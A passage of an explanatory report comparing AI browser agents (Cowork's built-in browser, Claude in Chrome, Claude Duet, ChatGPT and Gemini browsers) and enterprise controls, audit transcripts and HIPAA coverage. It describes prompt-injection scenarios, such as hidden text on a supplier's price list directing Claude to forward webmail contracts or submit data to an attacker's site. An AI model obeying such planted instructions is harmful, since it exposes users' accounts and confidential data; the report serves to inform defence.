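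The new default fits badly with Anthropic's advice to keep Claude away from financial accounts and other sensitive data, which the same page repeats for both browsers. Once a bank's cookies are imported, a planted instruction could get Claude to access the account, though importing them doesn't by itself make Claude visit the bank.

Single sign-on and email logins need the most care. Single sign-on lets a user sign in to many services with one account, such as a work Google or Microsoft account, so importing that login may give Claude access to services the user deliberately left out. Importing an email login carries a similar risk because many websites send password-reset links by email.

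Imported logins also remain available to later Cowork sessions on the same computer until they expire or the user clears the browsing data. eWeek calls the browser "disposable" but also warns that logins persist. A login imported for an invoice task in September could still work in October, when Claude reads an unfamiliar website for a different task.

### What the separation protects

Suppose a supplier's public price list contains hidden text telling Claude to open the user's webmail and forward the contracts in it. In Chrome, the user is probably signed in to the mailbox, and only Claude's training and Anthropic's automatic checks can stop the attack. In a new built-in browser, where the user hasn't signed in, Claude would find a login page, so the attack would fail even if Claude obeyed the instruction and no detector recognised it. Willison's preference for limiting what an agent can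 reach supports this kind of protection.

The built-in browser also reduces two risks of the extension. It doesn't take a screenshot of whatever page the user has open in Chrome. Manifold also reported flaws that let other Chrome extensions interfere with Claude in Chrome, but those extensions shouldn't be able to interfere with the built-in browser because they run in a different program.

Importing a site's login removes the protection for that site, because Claude is then signed in as the user, just as it is in Chrome. Importing two suppliers' logins exposes two accounts, but accepting the November default copies much of the user's Chrome profile into a browser meant to be separate from it.

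The built-in browser's isolation doesn't extend to the rest of the Cowork session. An email connector, for example, works without a browser login. When a task involves unfamiliar websites, switching off unnecessary connectors is therefore as important as choosing the built-in browser.

Prompt injection is still possible because Claude has to read web pages, and text hidden in them is the same in any browser. Anthropic says the built-in browser carries the same injection risks as other browser agents and uses the same safeguards as in Chrome. Even when Claude isn't logged in to any site, an attacker could make it report a false price or type details of the user's request into a form.

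In *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, Voorhees (2026) calls isolation a good starting point that doesn't solve every security issue. He had not yet been able to try the browser and relied on Anthropic's documentation, but his conclusion follows from the browser's design.

### One task for each browser

Collecting invoices suits the built-in browser because the task is long, the user doesn't need to watch every page, and Claude needs only the logins for the suppliers' portals. The side panel can also do it, and Anthropic used the task to advertise the panel on 12 August, two weeks before giving it as an example for the built-in browser. In the built-in browser, the user can import the portal logins and clear every other site, then keep working in Chrome while Claude collects the invoices. Text that an attacker has planted in one portal could still lead Claude to act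 in the other portals, but not in the user's webmail through the browser.

The drawback is that a user with forty suppliers first has to select forty sites and sign in again wherever a login has expired. The 1Password integration would help with the logins, but Anthropic says it requires Claude in Chrome, so people who rely on the integration have a reason to use Chrome for this task too.

Claude in Chrome is a better choice than the built-in browser for adding notes to a customer record the user has just opened after a call. Claude can see which record the user means, and the user is already signed in with the right account. In the built-in browser, Claude would first need a login and then have to find the customer, and it might confuse two companies with similar names. The task is also short enough for the user to watch. However, Claude in Chrome works in a browser with all the user's other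 logins. The record may also contain the kind of personal data that Anthropic advises keeping away from both browsers.

### Which browser Claude uses by default

People who already use Claude in Chrome keep it as their default for web tasks in Cowork, while everyone else gets the built-in browser. The extension's existing users have the most exposed logins, but they don't benefit from the built-in browser's separation from Chrome until they change the setting.

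The setting is called "Preferred browser". In late November, Anthropic's help page listed it under the Cowork settings, while its product page for the extension listed it under Capabilities. It may have moved in the merged version of Cowork and chat.

If the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one. This is convenient, but it can undo a choice the user made for security. For example, if someone who prefers the built-in browser starts a task from their phone while the desktop app is closed, Claude can't open that browser and may continue in Chrome, where it can use all their logins. Claude asks before switching only if the user named a particular browser in the request, so anyone who wants the isolation can write "use the built-in browser" in the task.

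Neither browser runs on the phone. A user can direct the built-in browser from a phone only while the desktop app is open and online on the computer. Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether the app must also be open for the Chrome extension. Claude can't use either browser when the computer is off.

### Do European browser-choice rules apply?

The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large platform companies designated by the European Commission. Article 6(3) requires them to show users a choice screen with the main browsers, search engines and virtual assistants. Constantin (2026) points out in The Next Web article *Claude now has its own browser* that Anthropic is not a designated gatekeeper and Claude is not one of the "core platform services" the Act covers. Anthropic can therefore switch on its own browser without offering users a list of competitors.

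Constantin considers this significant because Chrome accounts for close to 70% of the world's web traffic, according to the analytics company Statcounter, and Europe spent years trying to open up the browser market. Cowork's settings do offer little choice, since a Firefox user can copy logins into the built-in browser but can't have Claude work in Firefox.

The effect on competition is probably small for now, because the built-in browser opens for Claude's tasks and doesn't replace the browser people use for everything else. The gap in the rules would matter more if people did much of their browsing through agents, since the agent's maker would then decide which browser they used.

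Constantin describes the built-in browser as a tool for public information that can't access accounts unless the user logs in by hand. Constantin overlooks the cookie import and Anthropic's example of collecting invoices.

### Where other companies' agents browse

An agent can work in the user's own browser, in a separate browser on the same computer, or in a browser on the provider's servers.

| Where the agent browses | Examples | Logins it can use | Accounts a web attack could reach | With the computer off |
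|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own browser | Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome | Those already in the browser | Potentially any the user is signed in to | Browsing stops |
| Separate browser on the computer | Cowork's built-in browser, ChatGPT's built-in browser | Those the user adds | Those the user has added | Browsing stops |
| Provider's servers | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Claude Duet | Those the user adds | Those the user has added | Work continues until the agent needs the user |

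The table leaves out connectors, which can give an agent access to more accounts in any of these designs.

OpenAI offers all three and divides tasks between its two local options much as Anthropic does. In OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the example task for Chrome is comparing this week's and last week's figures on a dashboard the user has open, and the one for the built-in browser is researching how three companies use AI in customer support.

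ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the user's Chrome profile. It can also run extensions and manage passwords, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. These features make it more useful for everyday browsing, but each extension or saved password a user adds makes it less isolated.

OpenAI tried to replace the everyday browser with Atlas, a standalone browser, but shut it down in mid-August 2026, less than a year after releasing it. It moved Atlas's agent features into ChatGPT, and OpenAI also has a built-in browser. eWeek suggests that Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from OpenAI by putting a browser inside an app people already use, but the two companies seem to have reached much the same conclusion.

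Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, the AI model that can carry out tasks in the user's Chrome through the auto browse feature. If the user allows it, Google's password manager can sign in to websites for Gemini, as Google announced in *The new era of browsing*. The password manager doesn't share the passwords with Gemini, and the user can take over a task and hand it back, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

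At the end of July 2026, Google also connected its agent Gemini Spark to Chrome, starting in the United States. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that Spark can use signed-in accounts and saved credentials with the user's permission, and that sensitive actions still need approval. Saved credentials let Spark work on sites where the user isn't currently signed in. Claude in Chrome needs something like the 1Password integration to do the same.

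### A browser on the provider's servers

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's counterpart to Cowork, has a cloud browser. In July, the browser could use only public websites. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if a site required a login or payment. OpenAI added a way to sign in on 25 August, the day before Anthropic announced its built-in browser.

When ChatGPT reaches a login page, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then enters the password in a form that sends it directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see the password and that ChatGPT doesn't store it. But the browser keeps the signed-in session for later tasks until it expires or the user deletes it. Notebookcheck points out that this session stays on a computer at OpenAI. The user therefore has to trust the company to protect it, whereas cookies in a local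 browser are only as safe as the user's own computer.

In exchange, the work doesn't depend on the user's computer. ChatGPT could check a supplier's portal at 6 am with the laptop shut, pausing if it needed a login or a confirmation. Cowork can also run a scheduled task at that hour, but it can't open the portal in a browser until the computer is on.

Websites are more likely to block a cloud browser than a local one. OpenAI warns that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may still block ChatGPT. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes mixed results in August. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac, where some sites blocked the login and the controls sometimes froze when he tried to take over. It worked better on his iPhone, where he solved a captcha by hand and the agent then retrieved the data he wanted.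 He could later use the same logins from his Mac because the session was on OpenAI's servers.

One person ran this test when the feature was new, so the failures may not be typical of how it works now. But portals that block automated visitors are a lasting problem for this design, and a browser on the user's computer may be the only option for them.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic added a cloud browser to its products on 21 October 2026 with Claude Duet, a separate app for what it calls a proactive agent. Duet monitors the user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning and messages the user when something needs attention. It also carries out tasks such as arranging meetings or preparing forecasts. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as its competitors.

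Claude can also browse through Duet, which has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can keep working when the user's devices are off. Duet doesn't change how Claude in Chrome or Cowork's built-in browser works. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that users enter passwords in a form inside the Claude app, which encrypts them and sends them directly to the cloud browser. The model has no access to passwords, cookies or the tokens that keep connected apps signed in.

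A user of the Taiwanese programmers' forum iT邦幫忙, 17802032796 (2026), gives a more technical account in *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案* ("Claude Duet's four credential defences, which you can bring back to your own projects"). The post summarises Anthropic's safety documentation. The browser runs in its own virtual machine, and the model can send it only a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking or typing. The model receives the page's text and any downloaded files, but not the page's code or cookies.

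An attacker who deceives Claude therefore shouldn't be able to steal a cookie and use it elsewhere. But Claude can still act within the signed-in session, so the attacker may not need the cookie. To limit this risk, Anthropic uses the action classifier and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps.

Duet can make payments and create accounts if the user approves each one, while Anthropic's November guide to the Claude in Chrome extension prohibits both. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even with approval.

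According to the forum post, Duet also identifies itself to websites as an agent, and Anthropic contacted some large sites before the launch so they could block it. Claude in Chrome's requests generally look like the user's own. A supplier might therefore block Duet from a portal that the user can open with the extension.

Few people can choose Duet yet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) opened a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reported that Team and Enterprise accounts were excluded for now. An invited user could have Duet collect invoices overnight, but would first have to sign in to each supplier's portal through the password form. Anthropic plans to add 1Password support so users wouldn't have to type each password.

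## Controls and records for organisations, August to December 2026

On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide which browsers Claude can use and which websites it can open. On Enterprise plans, security staff can also retrieve transcripts of employees' sessions. Anthropic changed several of these controls between August and November 2026, so older instructions may be wrong.

### Four switches and the side panel

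Four settings matter most for browser work. These are their defaults as Anthropic described them in November, for organisations that don't use its special configuration for health data:

| Switch | What it makes available | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The extension | On | On, unless an owner had already turned it off |
| Cowork | Cowork as a whole | On | On |
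| Run Cowork in the cloud | Sessions on Anthropic's servers | On | Off |
| Built-in browser | The browser in the desktop app | On | On, unless an owner had turned it off |

Enterprise employees get the Cowork side panel only if the first three switches are on and Chrome has the extension. The built-in browser does not affect this. In an Enterprise organisation that has never changed its settings, cloud sessions are the only one of the three switches that is off, so employees who install the extension see the classic side panel. Anthropic says the panel changes without a reinstallation once an owner turns on cloud sessions.

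In Anthropic's November guide, Enterprise owners also have to grant the cloud capability to a group of employees through a custom role. Anthropic's side panel instructions omit this step. If the switches are on but a team, such as finance, still has the classic panel, the team's role is the first thing to check.

If an owner turns on cloud sessions for another reason, such as letting employees follow tasks on their phones, new tasks in the side panel will also start with automatic approval. Owners can remove that mode, or keep it available but have new tasks start with manual approval. If an owner changes only the starting mode, employees who have already picked a mode keep it.

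On both plans, employees can't permanently approve connector tools that change data by default, but an owner can allow it. A finance employee who has Claude email a supplier must therefore approve the email tool again for each task. This closes a gap in the automatic mode, where permanently approved tools can run without a check by the action classifier.

### The Enterprise default changed from off to on

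On 12 August, Anthropic announced that the extension was off by default on Enterprise plans. In the last week of August, Anthropic's administrator page listed both the extension and the new built-in browser as off by default. By 5 October, Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* listed both as on by default unless an owner had already turned them off.

Only Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) gives an exact date for the change, 10 September for both browsers. Harmonic, which offers help with securing Claude, last updated the guide on 14 September, so the change was at least known by then.

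Anthropic hasn't confirmed Harmonic's date. Anthropic's release notes for 10 September cover only a new reporting feature, but they don't list every change, so the omission is weak evidence against the date. Anthropic's own pages are consistent with Harmonic's date, but also with any other day between late August and 5 October.

An administrator who read the August announcement and did nothing may now have both browsers switched on. Anthropic exempted owners who had "already disabled" the extension, but leaving the switch in its original position probably doesn't count as disabling it. Harmonic advises administrators to check the setting instead of assuming it is still off.

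The new default affects the built-in browser more than the extension, because the built-in browser comes with the desktop app, while someone still has to install the extension. Cookie import is also on by default, according to Anthropic's November instructions. Someone on the finance team could therefore copy the logins for forty suppliers, the company's bank and a work mailbox into Claude's browser before the IT department has considered the risk.

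Owners can turn off cookie import separately. The change can take up to an hour to reach a running desktop app, and it doesn't remove cookies that employees have already imported.

### Limiting Claude to approved websites

Since December 2025, companies have been able to give the extension an allowlist of websites Claude may open and a blocklist of websites it may never open. In September, Harmonic found that Anthropic's pages were inconsistent about whether these lists also covered the built-in browser. Anthropic's October page states that the same lists cover both the extension and the built-in browser.

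The lists restrict Claude, not the employee. If someone types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still opens, with a banner about the company's policy, but Claude can't use its tools there.

For the finance team, the administrator could put the forty supplier portals on the allowlist. If one portal contained a planted instruction to submit data to an attacker's website, the browser would block Claude from opening that website. The list wouldn't stop Claude from acting in another supplier's portal, because that site is also approved. Some portals may keep their invoices or login pages at a different address, which the administrator would also have to add.

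Harmonic recommends turning both browsers off or allowing only five to ten trusted domains. That is too few for all forty suppliers but enough for a trial. For companies that use a blocklist instead, Harmonic suggests adding banks, payroll systems, health portals, password managers and cloud control panels, none of which Claude blocks by default.

The lists apply only to the two browsers. Claude can also search the web, fetch pages without a browser and use connectors, which have their own controls. Separate network rules cover the code Claude runs, but Anthropic says they don't apply to web search, web fetch or Claude in Chrome. A company that wants to block Claude from a website completely has to check each of these routes.

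Internal websites need the same attention. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions can't reach private network addresses by default. But the browser on an employee's computer can usually open the company's internal dashboards, and with the extension, Claude can use them too.

### Permissions by role and a cautious pilot

On Team plans, the switch for the Chrome extension applies to the whole organisation. Enterprise organisations that use custom roles can also grant or withhold the extension by role, and access to Cowork doesn't include access to the extension. Such an organisation could therefore give its finance team both and its sales team only Cowork.

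A role can only narrow what the organisation's switch allows. Harmonic warns against giving a role "All capabilities", because the role then receives each new capability as Anthropic releases it.

Anthropic recommends this order for a pilot:

1. Turn on the extension for the organisation.
2. Set a restrictive allowlist of specific, trusted sites.
3. Use the company's existing IT controls to limit who can install the extension.
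4. Give the participants Anthropic's safety guide.
5. Collect feedback and widen access over time.

The finance department might begin with three employees and five portals that show little sensitive data. Other employees could install the extension between the first and third steps, but an administrator can prevent this by restricting installation first.

The third step also doesn't affect the built-in browser, which everyone with the desktop app may already have. A company that wants to test only the extension has to switch off the built-in browser separately.

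Employees can also get around the pilot's limits by signing in to the extension with a personal subscription, which isn't subject to the company's lists. Anthropic's Chrome policy forceLoginOrgUUID ties the extension to one organisation. Enterprise customers can also block personal Claude accounts on the company network, but Harmonic notes that Anthropic doesn't list the extension among the products this covers, so the Chrome policy is safer for the browser. The 1Password integration stays off until the organisation enables it.

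Since 5 August, Enterprise customers have also been able to test inference hooks, which send an employee's prompt to the company's own security server to be allowed or denied before Claude processes it. The finance department could use this to stop employees from sending bank details to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Cowork as covered, but not the classic side panel. On 5 November, Anthropic presented inference hooks again as part of a larger set of Enterprise controls that includes a security centre. Several of these controls were still in beta.

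### How Cowork became visible to compliance staff

In February 2026, Cowork's activity did not appear in any of the three places where an Enterprise customer would normally look for it: the audit log, the Compliance API and exports of the organisation's data. The audit log lists events such as sign-ins and changes to settings, and security staff use the Compliance API to retrieve records of members' use of Claude. Syracuse University kept Cowork off mainly for this reason, and quoted Anthropic's advice not to enable it for regulated work that requires audit trails.

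In April, before it improved the Compliance API, Anthropic expanded Cowork's support for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending event data to a company's monitoring system. Cowork could now report its tool calls, the files it read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule had approved an action. Anthropic still says this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

On 3 August, the Compliance API began to return transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone. On 11 August, one day before the side panel announcement, Anthropic added sessions that run on employees' computers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* presented both additions as a beta for Enterprise customers. The beta ended on 26 August, the day the extension became generally available.

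Press accounts and guides that still say the Compliance API doesn't cover Cowork are out of date. Harmonic reversed its earlier guidance and called this the most consequential correction in its guide. Syracuse's page was right in February but no longer reflects what Enterprise customers can see. Team customers still have no Compliance API and have to rely on OpenTelemetry.

Two of the three original gaps may remain. In mid-September, the audit log export still had no event types for Cowork, according to Harmonic. It isn't clear whether data exports now include Cowork.

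Companies should enable the Compliance API before a pilot begins. Its Activity Feed, which lists events such as changes to settings, goes back only to the day the company first enabled the API. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* adds that sessions on employees' computers won't appear if they ended before recording began.

### What the record of an invoice session contains

A transcript contains the employee's prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text they returned. It also identifies the user and gives the time of each message. If someone on the finance team asks why Claude entered €4,300 for a supplier, a reviewer can often find the page text the figure came from.

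Transcripts leave out images and PDFs, and those from sessions on an employee's computer show a placeholder instead. This is a serious gap for browser work, because Claude often reads pages through screenshots and many invoices are PDFs. An invoice's amount may appear in Claude's reply, but the reviewer can't compare it with what Claude saw, so the team needs to save the invoices separately. Transcripts also leave out Claude's reasoning, so the reviewer can't tell why it took an action.

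Different questions about the same invoice task lead to different records:

| What the company wants to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What the employee asked Claude to do | Session transcript |
| What text Claude read on a portal | Session transcript, with long results cut to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more |
| What a screenshot or PDF showed | Not in the transcript |
| Whether a person approved an action | OpenTelemetry |
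| What the session cost | OpenTelemetry or Anthropic's separate analytics interface |
| Whether an owner changed the cookie-import setting | Compliance API, but not as its own event in the audit log export |

The supplier's records won't fill these gaps, because Claude's visits look like traffic from the employee's own computer.

Anthropic doesn't make clear where a session started in the Cowork side panel appears. Its documentation groups the extension's "built-in chat", presumably the classic panel, with sessions on the user's computer, and Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone with those in the cloud. A session started in the side panel fits neither description exactly. The administrator could run a test task and search for it in both places before the finance team starts work.

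The classic panel's own coverage is probably recent. Harmonic's list of covered products from mid-September doesn't include the extension.

Transcripts need protection too, because Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, personal data or web addresses in sessions on employees' computers. If Claude reads a page with a supplier's bank details, anyone at the company who can retrieve the transcript may be able to read them.

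Anthropic keeps transcripts of these sessions for six years by default, or for the period the organisation has set. Anthropic says transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period. Harmonic reports that when a user deletes content from their Claude account, the Compliance API shows the deletion but no longer returns the content. A company that may need a session as evidence should copy it promptly.

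### Health data

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to sign a business associate agreement with companies that handle protected health data for them. Since 14 July 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to review Anthropic's agreement and enable its HIPAA configuration themselves.

As of November, Anthropic's HIPAA agreement covers Cowork sessions in the desktop app, provided the organisation has a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan and its primary owner has applied the HIPAA configuration to Cowork's local mode. An owner can turn Cowork on without that configuration, but the agreement won't cover it. Harmonic's September statement that the agreement excluded Cowork is out of date.

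The configuration disables cloud sessions and the built-in browser, and no setting re-enables them. A hospital can therefore have Cowork under the agreement or the Cowork side panel, but not both. If it turns on the extension, its staff get the classic panel. Anthropic's statement about coverage mentions only Cowork in the desktop app, so the agreement may not cover the extension.

Organisations with HIPAA enabled also get fewer records from the Compliance API. For sessions on employees' computers, it returns only those from Cowork and Claude Code, and it keeps them for at most 30 days. It doesn't return sessions from the classic panel. If the hospital's finance team collected invoices there, the API would give the hospital no transcript of the work, even if no patient data was involved.

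### Data that Anthropic keeps

Some companies have a zero data retention arrangement, under which a provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Anthropic doesn't support this for Claude in Chrome or Cowork. An Enterprise customer can set its own retention period of 30 days or more.

Anthropic can also keep the latest screenshot with its record of a safety check, in either browser. Its 5 October instructions for administrators describe the safety checks but don't mention these screenshots; the November version does. Companies that approved the browsers based on the earlier version may need to review that decision. The page gives no retention period for the screenshots. A screenshot of the finance team's work could show a supplier's bank details, and the company couldn't retrieve the image through its own transcripts.
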